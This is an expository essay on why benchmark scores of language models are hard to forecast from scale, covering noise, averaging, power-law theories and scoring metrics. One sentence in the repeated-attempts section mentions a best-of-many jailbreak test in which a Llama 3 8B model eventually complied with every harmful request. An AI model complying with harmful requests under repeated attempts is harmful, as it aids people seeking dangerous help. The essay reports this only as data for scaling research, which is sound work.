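If some tasks consistently improve faster than others, a task that improved a lot with one increase in model size should improve a lot with the next. Alyssa Vance tested this with published scores in *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* (2022), a post on the online forum LessWrong. For each task, she calculated the gain from a small to a medium-sized model and the gain from that model to a large one, then checked whether the two gains were correlated across tasks.

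On individual BIG-bench tasks and MMLU subjects, gains up to the 7-billion-parameter Gopher model did not predict gains from that model to the 280-billion-parameter one. For PaLM, the gain from 8 to 62 billion parameters accounted for only 4% of the variation in the gain from 62 to 540 billion (R² = 0.04). Vance concluded that a task's recent improvement has "exactly zero predictive power" for its next one.

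In the comments, the writer Gwern replied that pairs of models are too noisy and too close in scale for such a test. A score depends on which questions are in the test and on random variation in a single training run. Successive PaLM models differ in size by a factor of only about eight or nine, so there is little real improvement to distinguish from this noise. Many MMLU subjects have only about 100 questions with four choices each. If a model guesses on such a test, its score has a standard deviation of 4.3 points, and the difference between two guessing models' scores has a standard deviation of about 6 points.

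Vance answered that noise should make the correlation negative, not zero. She was right about pure noise. Call the three scores y₁, y₂ and y₃. The gains are then

g₁ = y₂ − y₁ and g₂ = y₃ − y₂

The middle score appears in both, with opposite signs. If the medium-sized model happens to score 5 points too high, the first gain is 5 points too large and the second is 5 points too small. Suppose that all tasks really improve by the same amount and that each score has independent noise with variance σ². The covariance of the gains is then −σ², because the middle score is the only noise they share. Each gain contains the noise of two scores, so its variance is 2σ². The correlation is

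r = −σ² / 2σ² = −0.5

Vance did find a negative correlation when she used only the smaller Gopher models, those with up to 7 billion parameters. These models scored close to chance, so noise should dominate their results.

But a correlation of zero doesn't mean that progress is unpredictable. Suppose that tasks do differ in how fast they improve, that these rates have a variance of τ² across tasks, and that each task keeps exactly the same rate in both steps. This adds τ² to the covariance and to both variances:

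r = (τ² − σ²) / (τ² + 2σ²)

If τ² equals σ², the correlation is zero, even though every task improves at a constant rate. A correlation of 0.2, which corresponds to PaLM's R² of 0.04, requires τ² to be only 1.75 times σ².

Vance considered that the two effects might cancel out, but thought it unlikely that this would happen every time. It is less of a coincidence than it sounds, because the formula only requires τ² to be between half of σ² and twice σ² for r to stay between −0.2 and 0.25, and R² below 0.07. With about 60 tasks, chance also shifts r by about 0.13 in either direction.

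Gwern's point about scale fits PaLM better than the other comparisons. The 280-billion Gopher model is 40 times as large as the 7-billion one, so those two models are not too close. Vance also compared gains within the Gopher series with gains from Gopher to Chinchilla, but by Wei and colleagues' figures, Chinchilla took only 3% more compute than the largest Gopher model. Chinchilla is better mainly because DeepMind split the compute differently between parameters and data.

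Other commenters suggested that S-shaped curves could explain the result without any noise. Suppose each task jumps once, all jumps are the same size, and a tenth of the tasks jump at the first step and another tenth at the second. The correlation between the gains at the two steps is then −0.11, which gives an R² of about 0.01. In this case, past gains really would be almost useless for predicting which tasks will improve next.

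A correlation near zero could therefore come from steady progress hidden by noise or from jumps that can't be predicted from earlier gains. Three models per task are too few to tell which. Epoch AI's success with many more models suggests that noise hid at least some real regularity in Vance's data.

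## Why does averaging produce a smooth curve?

An average can be smoother and easier to forecast than the tasks in it for two statistical reasons. Forecasts that are too high for some tasks and too low for others can cancel out, and abrupt improvements on different tasks can come at different levels of compute, so the average rises more gradually.

### Errors that cancel out

Suppose a forecaster predicts scores on N tasks. The forecasts are right on average, but the error for each task has a standard deviation of σ. We can split the error for task i into two parts:

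eᵢ = s + dᵢ

Here s is the shared error, which is the same for every task, and dᵢ is the task-specific deviation, which is independent from one task to the next. Let ρ be the fraction of the variance that comes from s. Since s is all that two tasks have in common, ρ is also the correlation between their errors. Averaging leaves s as it is but divides the variance of the deviations by N:

Var(average error) = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N = σ²[1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ]

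With σ = 15 points, the standard deviation of the average's error, in points, is:

| Tasks in the average | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 7.9 | 9.9 |
| 17 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 8.3 |
| no limit | 0 | 4.7 | 8.2 |

If the errors are independent, averaging 17 tasks cuts the typical error from 15 points to 3.6. Even a correlation of 0.1 between the errors raises that to 5.9 points, and adding more tasks can't bring it below 4.7. At that correlation, shared error makes up only a tenth of the variance for a single task but about two thirds of the variance for the 17-task average.

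The formula assumes that σ and ρ are the same for all tasks, which is never quite true. It also assumes that the method has no general bias. A method that overestimates every task's score by 5 points will also overestimate the average by 5 points.

### Where shared errors come from

In a two-step prediction, every task forecast depends on the same forecast of loss. If the large model has a higher loss than predicted, it will probably score lower than predicted on most tasks. The task forecasts also rely on the same few small models and often use the same kind of curve.

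Changing a model's architecture can also affect many tasks at once. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* compares 58 saved models across eight architectures. For each task, the paper fits a line relating pretraining loss to how well models with the standard architecture predict the correct answers, then measures how far the other architectures depart from that line. Much of the improvement on the tasks followed loss, but some architectures did better than expected from their loss. These extra gains were especially large on several reading-comprehension tasks and on Dyck Languages, a test of closing brackets in the right order. If a developer switched architectures between the small models and the large one, the prediction errors would therefore be partly shared across the suite, and more so among the reading tasks.

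Results in *Signal and Noise* suggest that errors are more strongly correlated among similar tasks. These are its relative errors when it forecast the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model from models with at most 1 billion:

| Group | Error of the group's average | Errors of two tasks in the group |
|---|---|---|
| 6 math tasks | 46.0% | Minerva MATH 11.9%, GSM8K 38.6% |
| 4 code tasks | 29.5% | HumanEval 9.2%, MBPP 23.6% |
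| 19 knowledge tasks | 0.8% | MMLU 4.3%, ARC Challenge 9.7% |
| all 30 tasks | 2.3% | |

If forecast errors were independent, the error in a six-task average should be about 40% of a typical task's error. But the math average missed by more than either of the two math tasks in the table, and the code average did the same. Small models solve few math or code problems, so forecasts for all these tasks are probably wrong for the same reason. This evidence is only suggestive, because the other tasks in each group may have missed by more, the paper fits each average with its own curve, and low scores inflate relative errors. Still, errors seem to cancel much more in an average over a broad suite than in an average over one subject.

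### Was the 0.05% miss luck?

The formula also gives a rough check on the back-test by Gadre and colleagues, whose forecast of RedPajama's 17-task average missed by 0.05%. Their four single-task forecasts for that model had a root-mean-square error of 15.6%. If the errors on all 17 tasks were about this large and independent, the average would typically miss by 15.6% / √17, or 3.8%. A normally distributed error with that standard deviation would fall within 0.05% of zero only about 1% of the time.

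The same calculation works for the other training texts, and for the forecasts made without the 1.4-billion-parameter model:

| Models in the fit | Training text | Typical single-task error | Expected error of the average if ρ = 0 | Actual error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all six | C4 | 43.8% | 10.6% | 0.14% |
| all six | RedPajama | 15.6% | 3.8% | 0.05% |
| all six | RefinedWeb | 43.8% | 10.6% | 2.94% |
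| without the 1.4B model | C4 | 57.2% | 13.9% | 0.42% |
| without the 1.4B model | RedPajama | 17.4% | 4.2% | 10.64% |
| without the 1.4B model | RefinedWeb | 9.5% | 2.3% | 15.79% |

With all six models in the fit, the forecast error for each average was smaller than we would expect if the single-task errors were independent. The C4 result would have had only about a 1% chance under independence, so luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The single-task errors probably exaggerate how much error there was to cancel, because the average had its own curve and badly fitted curves for single tasks didn't affect its forecast. HellaSwag alone accounts for more than 80% of the sum of squared errors for C4 and for RefinedWeb.

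Noise in training also suggests that the two smallest errors were partly luck. A model's score fluctuates even late in training. *Signal and Noise* reports that the accuracy of 1-billion-parameter models on ARC Challenge varied over a range of 1.7 points across their last 30 checkpoints, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.4 points if the scores are normally distributed. If 17 tasks fluctuated this much independently, their average would still have a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, while the RedPajama forecast was off by only 0.02. *Signal and Noise* argues that a forecast's error can be smaller than the noise in the score it predicts only by chance.

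The last two rows show the opposite. Without the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the RedPajama average missed by 2.5 times as much as expected from independent errors, and the RefinedWeb average by almost 7 times as much. Even perfectly correlated errors would give the RefinedWeb average a typical error of only 9.5%. Either the four tasks are a poor guide to the other tasks in the average, or the forecasts for most of the 17 tasks were wrong in the same direction. The second explanation would make sense for a longer extrapolation, because an assumed curve that bends in the wrong place does so for many tasks at once.

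These are rough estimates, because they rest on only four tasks per row and combine relative errors with different denominators.

### Jumps at different levels of compute

Averaging can also produce a smooth curve without any errors cancelling. Imagine ten tasks, each of which a model either fails or solves completely. The first jumps from 0 to 100% at 10^20 operations of training compute, and each of the others jumps at 2.15 times the compute of the one before, so the last jumps at 10^23. The table compares these tasks with a second set of ten, in which the first and last jump at the same points but the other eight all jump between 3 × 10^21 and 6 × 10^21.

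| Training compute | Average, evenly spread jumps | Average, bunched jumps |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 10% | 10% |
| 10^21 | 40% | 10% |
| 10^22 | 70% | 90% |
| 10^23 | 100% | 100% |

If the jumps are evenly spread, the average rises by 30 points for every tenfold increase in compute, even though no single task improves gradually. The curve rises in steps of 10 points, but with 100 tasks each step would be only 1 point.

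Suppose a forecaster has results for models up to 10^22 operations, and a straight line through the averages correctly predicts 100% at 10^23. Every model so far has scored zero on three of the tasks. If the forecaster predicts that those scores will stay at zero, each of the three forecasts is 100 points too low. The errors are all in the same direction, so averaging the single-task forecasts gives 70%, which is 30 points too low. The straight-line forecast is right only because the remaining tasks jump at the same rate as the earlier ones, and it can't be used to predict which of the three will jump next.

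If many tasks jump at about the same scale, their average is hardly easier to forecast than a single task. A forecaster who has seen 10% at both 10^20 and 10^21 has no reason to expect 90% at 10^22. The Gopher models' abrupt rise on MMLU, which Ganguli and colleagues describe, may be an example. All the MMLU subjects use the same question format, so a model that learns to handle it could improve on many of them at once.

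If each task jumps from 0 to 100% at some threshold of compute, the average score at any level of compute is the share of tasks whose thresholds are below that level. The shape of the average curve depends on how the thresholds are distributed. If they form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average follows an S-curve. *EdgeBench* discusses a similar explanation for its own S-curves, which plot scores against the time an AI system spends learning in an environment. In that explanation, many independent factors multiply to make a problem difficult, which gives the difficulties roughly this distribution, and the system solves the problems from easiest to hardest. Another S-curve fits the data almost equally well and has a different explanation, that what the system has already learned helps it learn the rest. *EdgeBench* prefers this second explanation because its mechanism seems more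 plausible, but acknowledges that the fit doesn't show which is right.

Whether thresholds spread out or bunch together may depend on which skills the tasks share. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) tracks performance on simple skills and their combinations during pretraining, and finds that combined skills reliably appear after their components. Tasks that need different skills would then tend to have different thresholds. If many tasks require the same missing skill, they could improve together when the model learns it.

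### Jumps hidden in the loss curve

Pretraining loss is also an average over millions of predictions, so it could hide jumps in the same way. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for such jumps by splitting up the loss of small models during training. They separated the loss by token, then split each token's change in loss into contributions from different directions in which the model's parameters had moved. Finally, they grouped tokens whose contributions changed at the same time.

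One model, with 9 million parameters, learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the tokens by their ordinary loss curves mostly separated the digits of the answer, but it didn't isolate carrying, the step in which a 1 moves to the next column. In the best group, 51% of the tokens involved a carry. When the loss was split by direction, this rose to 97%. A second model, with 40 million parameters, was trained on Wikipedia. Splitting its loss by direction produced groups of tokens that matched particular grammatical constructions. In some of these groups, the loss dropped suddenly along one direction while the ordinary loss curve stayed smooth.

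This supports the idea that a smooth loss curve can contain many abrupt changes, at least in models with three layers. But a sudden drop in loss along one direction isn't necessarily a sudden gain in ability, since movement along other directions can offset it. The abrupt changes also occur while a single model is training, so they don't show how scores differ between smaller and larger finished models.

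### Skills learned in order of usefulness

Staggered thresholds can explain why an average is smooth, but they don't explain why loss follows a power law in particular. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose an explanation based on three assumptions:

1. What a model learns consists of separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, each of which it has either learned or not.
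2. Models learn the most useful quanta first, and larger models learn more of them.
3. The frequency with which text requires each quantum follows a power law. The k-th most common one is needed with probability p_k, which is proportional to k^(−(α+1)).

In the simplest version, each prediction depends on one quantum. The loss on that prediction is b before the model has learned the quantum and a afterwards. A model that has learned the first n quanta then has an average loss of

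L_n = a + (b − a) · (p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + …)

The sum in parentheses is the share of predictions that need something the model hasn't learned yet. Adding up the terms k^(−(α+1)) from n + 1 onward gives approximately a constant times n^(−α), so

L_n ≈ a + constant · n^(−α)

This is the power law from the first section, with a as the floor. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, and the excess loss falls as a power of model size with exponent α. If a model instead needs a fixed number of examples to learn each quantum, rare quanta require much more text, and the exponent for data is lower, α/(α + 1).

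Michaud and colleagues first tested this on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. A small neural network received a string of zeros and ones, in which the first 500 digits identified the subtask. The network had to determine whether three of the remaining 100 digits contained an odd or even number of ones, and each subtask used a different set of three positions. The researchers set α to 0.4, so the most common subtask appeared about 630 times (100^1.4) as often as the hundredth most common.

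The networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. They failed at each subtask until the network or training set reached an approximate threshold size, and succeeded above it, but the average loss over all subtasks followed a power law. The curves were less regular for network size than for the amount of data, possibly because the random starting values affected which subtasks a network learned. The experiment confirms that the mechanism works when the data have the assumed structure, but it doesn't show that ordinary text has this structure.

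### Does the theory fit real language models?

Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models of several sizes on each of about 10 million tokens. If each prediction depended on one quantum, the loss on each token would fall suddenly at some model size. Some tokens followed this pattern, but on most the loss fell at several sizes. The theory can account for this if most predictions draw on many quanta. Michaud and colleagues call such predictions polygenic, after traits that depend on many genes.

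This makes the theory harder to test, because enough small jumps can approximate any gradual curve. The sudden drops are not firm evidence either, because there was only one model of each size and some of the drops could be noise.

A second test measured how often models use different skills. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped tokens whose loss depended on the model's parameters in similar ways. Many groups were recognizable skills, such as continuing a numbered sequence. The average loss of the Pythia models fell with size with an exponent of about 0.083, so the theory predicts that group sizes should fall with rank with an exponent of about −1.08. The measured value was −1.24. The researchers estimate an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the measurement is compatible with the prediction, but the test is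 weak because the range from −1.04 to −1.44 corresponds to values of α from 0.04 to 0.44. Learning ten times as many quanta would reduce the excess loss by only 9% at the lowest value of α and by 64% at the highest.

Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces. They note that gradual improvement seems typical of language models, and that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation.

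In the newest extension, *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) also consider how hard a skill is to learn given what the model already knows. In their theory, a model learns a skill sooner if many examples need it and if the model's existing skills make it easy to learn. They trained a network on 64 odd-or-even tasks similar to those above. The losses on single tasks dropped sharply at different times, while the weighted average fell over a period 22.6 times as long as the drop on the median task. The network generally learned more common tasks first, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and time of learning.

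They also built 32 tasks that each require one skill unique to the task and one shared with other tasks. On one of these tasks, the loss fell partway when the network learned the unique skill, levelled off for a while, and fell again when the network learned the shared skill. The loss on any other task that still required the shared skill should fall at the same time, which is one way thresholds can cluster.

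In a test with networks of different sizes, the fitted exponents were within 6% of the theory's predictions. The exponents for the amount of data were off by 10% to 27% and depended on which part of the curve the researchers fitted. Minniti and colleagues haven't tested the theory on natural language or large language models.

However, the power law doesn't require models to learn skills one at a time. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power-law distribution of subtasks from a model of the data, which supports the third assumption of Michaud and colleagues. But its theory suggests that networks learn many quanta gradually and in parallel, which conflicts with the idea that they learn each one suddenly, one after another.

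### Power laws from repeated attempts

A power law can also come from averaging smooth curves that aren't power laws themselves. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) show this in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* for a trained model that stays fixed while it makes several attempts at each problem. Their result concerns the number of attempts, not training compute.

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability that all k attempts fail is

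(1 − p)^k

This falls exponentially with k. With p = 10%, for example, the model still fails 35% of the time after 10 attempts, but less than 0.003% of the time after 100. Yet earlier work had found that for a whole set of problems, the average failure rate fell much more slowly, approximately as a power law. (Strictly, the power law applies to the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which is almost equal to the failure rate once failures are rare.)

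The explanation is that problems differ in difficulty. Suppose the success probabilities of the problems are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate is then exactly 1/(k + 1):

| Attempts | Failure rate, one problem with p = 10% | Average failure rate, p spread evenly from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% |
| 10 | 35% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.1% |

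After many attempts, the model has solved nearly all the easy problems, and almost all the remaining failures come from problems with a tiny p. As k grows, harder and harder problems dominate the average, so it falls more slowly. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). They also prove the converse under mild conditions, so we can infer from a power law in the average how the hardest problems are distributed.

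They checked this with data from Pythia models on 128 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with the number of attempts, and the distribution of success probabilities had the required concentration near zero. The distribution is the more informative finding, because the exponential fall follows from the independence of the attempts.

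The theory also explains why one version of Llama 3 8B was an exception. In a test of how many attempts it takes to get a model to comply with harmful requests, the failure rate for this model fell faster than any power law. The model eventually complied with every request, so no group of very hard cases slowed the fall in the average.

A forecaster can use this result by estimating the distribution of success probabilities and calculating the average curve from it. On artificial data, the relative error in the exponent was about a tenth of the error from fitting a line directly to the average. The hardest problems matter most but are also the hardest to measure. If a model fails all 1,000 attempts at a problem, its success probability could be one in 2,000 or one in a million. The method has to infer the shape of the distribution in this range from the number of problems that remain unsolved.

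For training compute, Schaeffer and colleagues offer an untested hypothesis. Pretraining loss might be a sum of many parts that shrink at different rates. As compute grows, the parts that shrink fastest would become negligible, and a power law might emerge from what remains. They also don't know why sets of problems have the right distribution of difficulty to produce a power law. They suggest that test designers deliberately include a range of difficulties, and that researchers are more likely to notice and publish cases in which a power law appears.

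### Smooth averages from smooth or abrupt tasks

A power law can come from averaging sudden jumps, as in the quantization model, or smooth exponential curves, as in the theory of repeated attempts. We can't tell from the average alone which kind of curve produced it. For example, if ten tasks all score 10% at 10^20 operations, 40% at 10^21, 70% at 10^22 and 100% at 10^23, their average at these four points is the same as that of the earlier ten tasks with evenly spread jumps. When the average rises by 30 points, every task that improves smoothly has gained 30 points, while in the set with jumps, three tasks have gone from failure to success and seven have stayed the same.

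A smooth average therefore doesn't show whether the individual tasks improve smoothly or abruptly. The average over all 46 tasks used by Gadre and colleagues was easy to forecast, even though Lourie and colleagues found that some of those tasks improved steadily and others jumped.

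## How much of a single task's irregularity is measurement?

A task's scores can look irregular because the models' abilities develop irregularly, or because the scores measure those abilities poorly. Forecasters can reduce measurement problems with longer tests, repeated measurements, different scoring or better-tuned small models. None of this helps much if an ability appears suddenly, or only in some training runs.

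### Too few questions

The items in a test are a sample of the questions its designers could have asked. If a model would get a share p of all such questions right, its score on n items has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With 200 items and a true score of 50%, that is 3.5 points. In an average over 17 such tasks, it is 0.9 points.

Extrapolation magnifies these errors. Suppose three models each use ten times as much compute as the one before, and their true scores rise in a straight line. A forecaster who draws a line through the first two measured scores, y₁ and y₂, predicts 2y₂ − y₁ for the third. The miss is

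y₃ − 2y₂ + y₁

If each score has independent noise with variance σ², the miss has variance (1 + 4 + 1)σ² and a standard deviation of about 2.4σ. That is 8.7 points for a 200-item task and 2.1 points for the 17-task average. Sampling error alone could therefore make single tasks look much less predictable than averages, even if every task improved perfectly steadily.

Real back-tests suffer less than this, because all the models answer the same items. If a test happens to contain too many easy questions, every model scores too high by a similar amount, and the shared part cancels out of the miss. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, measured how much scores on the same items vary between training runs. They trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in the random seed for their initial parameters. The table shows the results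 in points, averaged over training:

| Task | Items | Sampling error | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (causes and effects) | 100 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 164 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,165 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6,511 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Madaan and colleagues find that seed variation is generally well below the 95% confidence intervals. These intervals extend about two standard errors each way, so the table divides that distance by 1.96 to put both columns on the same scale. Seed variation is then smaller than sampling error for the first four tasks but larger for the last two, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. If each answer varied independently from run to run, the variance between seeds would be at most the sampling variance, p(1 − p)/n, so many answers on these two tasks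 must change together. Adding more questions of the same kind wouldn't remove this variation.

*Signal and Noise* also found that tests generally became more reliable as they grew to about 1,000 items, but some hardly improved beyond that. Scores on AutoBencher, a set of about 30,000 machine-written questions, fluctuated more during training than scores on a 300-item sample of ARC-Easy.

Sampling error can't explain the worst misses in Gadre and colleagues' back-test. HellaSwag has over 10,000 items, so its standard error is at most 0.5 points, but two of the three forecasts probably missed by tens of points.

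### Noise from training

A model's score also depends on when training stops and on the order of the training data. *Signal and Noise* reports results for 20 one-billion-parameter models, ten trained with different seeds and ten with different data orders. Tasks whose scores varied a lot between these models also varied a lot across the last checkpoints of a single run (R² of 0.82 for seeds and 0.86 for data order). Developers can therefore roughly identify noisy tasks from a single run, without training a large model several times.

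The paper measures noise as the standard deviation over the last 30 checkpoints, divided by the mean score:

| Task | 1.5 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| MMLU | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| OpenBookQA | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| HumanEval | 12.4% | 6.1% |
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 15.3% | 3.7% |
| Minerva MATH | 25.0% | 7.6% |
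| Minerva MATH 500 | 53.9% | 14.6% |
| average of all 30 tasks | 1.1% | 0.6% |

The percentages for math and code look large partly because small models score so low on these tasks. If a model solves 4% of the problems, a 25% fluctuation is only one percentage point. But one point is a lot when a forecaster has to fit a curve to scores that have risen by only three or four points so far.

Minerva MATH 500 uses 500 of the MATH problems, a tenth of the full test set, and its scores are about twice as noisy as the full version's. If all the noise were independent between problems, they would be about 3.2 times as noisy. The shorter test therefore accounts for much of the fluctuation, but the rest affects many problems at once.

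Averages can be noisy too. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the 30-task average fluctuated by 3.5%, much more than for the smaller or the larger model in the table. When the researchers estimated this noise from 5 of the 30 checkpoints, drawn at random, the estimate was off by more than 100% in 17% of draws. That is also the chance that a draw includes any particular checkpoint, so nearly all of the fluctuation probably came from one odd checkpoint. If that had been the final checkpoint, it could have spoiled a forecast of the average.

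*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* offers a more typical example of how noise cancels.

In the 2025 paper, the last 10% of a 1.6-billion-parameter model's training was run three times, each time with different data. Scores ranged from 63.1% to 64.8% on CommonsenseQA and from 73.8% to 75.1% on ARC-Easy, while the ten-task average stayed between 55.5% and 55.7%. If scores on the ten tasks varied independently, the standard deviation of the average would be about 0.16 points, and it was actually 0.1. Fully separate runs would probably differ more, since these three shared most of their training.

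### How much of the forecast error is noise?

Across the 30 tasks in *Signal and Noise*, those with noisier scores in the 13-billion-parameter model also had larger forecast errors (R² = 0.43). Some of this correlation arises because both quantities are measured relative to the task's score, so a low score inflates both. The R² therefore doesn't mean that noise causes 43% of the error.

A more direct test is to remove some of the noise and forecast again. The researchers replaced each small model's final score with the average over its last five checkpoints. They compared both sets of forecasts with an averaged score for the large model. The errors are in percentage points:

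| Task | Final checkpoints only | Averaged checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH 500 | 17.4 | 1.8 |
| GSM8K | 7.5 | 3.9 |
| BoolQ | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| HumanEval | 7.7 | 8.9 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 35.2 | 35.2 |
| GSM Symbolic P1 (altered word problems) | 27.2 | 83.6 |
| average of all 30 tasks | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Averaging reduced the median error over the 30 single tasks from 4.1 to 3.1 points, so this kind of noise accounts for perhaps a quarter of the typical error. The effect varied greatly between tasks. The forecast for Minerva MATH 500 went from useless to good, while the forecast for the full MATH test was already good, with an error of 1.1 points. Averaging made no difference on ARC-Challenge, where the large model's score fluctuated by only about 0.9 points, so noise in that score can't explain an error of 8.4 points. The forecast for GSM Symbolic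 P1 got much worse, which suggests that the fitted curve was unstable however carefully the researchers measured the scores.

Averaging checkpoints doesn't remove differences between seeds, and it can't correct a curve of the wrong shape. A quarter is therefore not an upper limit on what better measurement could achieve.

### Poorly tuned small models

A small model can also fall off the trend because its developers chose bad hyperparameters. *Small-Scale Experiments* tested how much this matters by fitting scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checking them on models with up to 268 million. The researchers varied how many combinations of settings they tried at each size before keeping the best:

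| Combinations tried per size | Resulting scaling law |
|---|---|
| 4 | not visible |
| 16 | too noisy to estimate reliably |
| 64 | visible, but extrapolates poorly |
| 256 | accurate |

Small models' sensitivity to their settings explains most of this. At 4 million parameters, four random choices of settings have only a 28% chance of coming within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 73% at 134 million. With little tuning, smaller models end up further from their best loss than larger ones, by amounts that vary from size to size. The resulting curve can be too steep or have bumps caused only by the choice of settings.

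With 64 tries, the chance exceeds 99% even for the smallest models, but a margin of 0.1 bits is still too wide for an accurate extrapolation. Even when the researchers fitted scaling laws to separate samples of 128 tuning runs at each of four model sizes, the curves agreed only near the data. They diverged further out because their estimates of the loss floor varied greatly.

These results concern loss, and the paper didn't run the same experiment on task scores. Poor tuning should still affect forecasts of task scores from compute, but it should affect a plot of scores against loss less, because a badly tuned model has a higher loss and a correspondingly worse score, which keeps it on the curve. Tuning small models takes fairly little compute. One run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as about 65,000 runs with 4 million, if data grows in proportion to model size.

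### How wrong answers affect a multiple-choice score

Even a well-tuned model with a predictable loss can have an unpredictable score on a multiple-choice test. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, trace the problem to the way researchers calculate the score. For each item, the calculation has four steps:

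1. Take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the text of the right answer.
2. Convert it back to a probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of all the answers offered. This gives the right answer's share.
4. Count the item as correct if the right answer has the largest share.

They did this for five families of models on 12 benchmarks. For every item, they calculated how strongly each step's result correlated with training compute across the models in a family. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of items had a correlation above 0.75 after the first step. The second step doesn't change the order of the models, so rank correlations stayed the same. Only about 40% of items were still above 0.75 after the third step, and even fewer were after the fourth. The decline was similar on the other benchmarks.

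Scores start to become less predictable at the third step because the wrong answers enter the calculation there. The table below uses invented numbers for one item with two choices. The Brier score, in the second-to-last column, is the sum of the squared differences between the shares and their ideal values, which are 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one. Lower scores are better.

| Model | Probability of right answer | Probability of wrong answer | Share of right answer | Brier score | Correct? |
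|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| small | 1% | 0.5% | 67% | 0.22 | yes |
| medium | 2% | 3% | 40% | 0.72 | no |
| large | 4% | 2% | 67% | 0.22 | yes |

The probability of the right answer doubles at each step, but the medium-sized model still gets the item wrong because the probability of the wrong answer has risen even faster. In real models, the probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to rise together as compute increases, probably because larger models are better at recognizing what kind of answer fits the question. But for a given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude.

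With more than two choices, even the right answer's share of the probability doesn't determine whether the model gets the item right. If that share is 40%, the model is correct when three wrong answers have 20% each, but incorrect when one wrong answer has 50%.

The Brier score is calculated from the shares in the third step, so it also depends on the wrong answers. It avoids accuracy's abrupt switch between correct and incorrect, but in the example it still gets worse and then recovers, as accuracy does. In the real data, it correlated with compute about as weakly as the shares did.

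Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these effects don't average out over a test, because accuracy responds nonlinearly to shifts in probability. This seems right if models give wrong answers more probability on many items at once, as in the inverse-scaling tasks where medium-sized models choose a distractor. But if the shifts are unrelated across items, some answers will become correct as others become incorrect, and the total over a thousand items can still be smooth. Schaeffer and colleagues report correlations for single items, which don't show how much of the irregularity remains in a task's total score.

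### All-or-nothing scoring

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models can't predict it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, reply that many of these sudden gains come from the choice of metric. Suppose an answer is L tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent. If the answer counts only when every token is right, then

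accuracy = p^L

For an answer of five tokens:

| Probability of getting each token right | Accuracy | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 95% | 0.05 |

Accuracy rises by 14 points as p goes from 50% to 70%, and by 42 points as p goes from 70% to 90%. The expected number of wrong tokens falls by one in both cases.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Accuracy rose abruptly with model size when the answers were long. The same outputs improved steadily when scored by how many tokens would have to be changed, added or deleted to correct each answer. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. A short test can easily miss such low accuracy, because a model that solves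 one problem in 1,000 has an 82% chance of scoring zero on 200 problems.

In BIG-bench, two metrics accounted for more than 92% of the claimed cases of emergence. One requires an exact match with the correct answer, and the other counts multiple-choice items as right or wrong. Both are very common in BIG-bench, which weakens the figure as evidence that the metrics cause the apparent emergence. Changing the metric is a better test. Google's LaMDA models showed abrupt gains on some multiple-choice tasks, but the abruptness disappeared when the researchers used the Brier score.

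This helps a forecaster who can predict p, but it doesn't make accuracy easy to predict. If the forecast for p is 85% and the result is 90%, the forecast accuracy on a five-token answer is 44% and the actual accuracy is 59%, so an error of 5 points becomes one of 15. A forecaster also can't always switch to a metric that gives partial credit. Someone who wants to know whether a model can add needs to know whether it gets every digit of the sum right.

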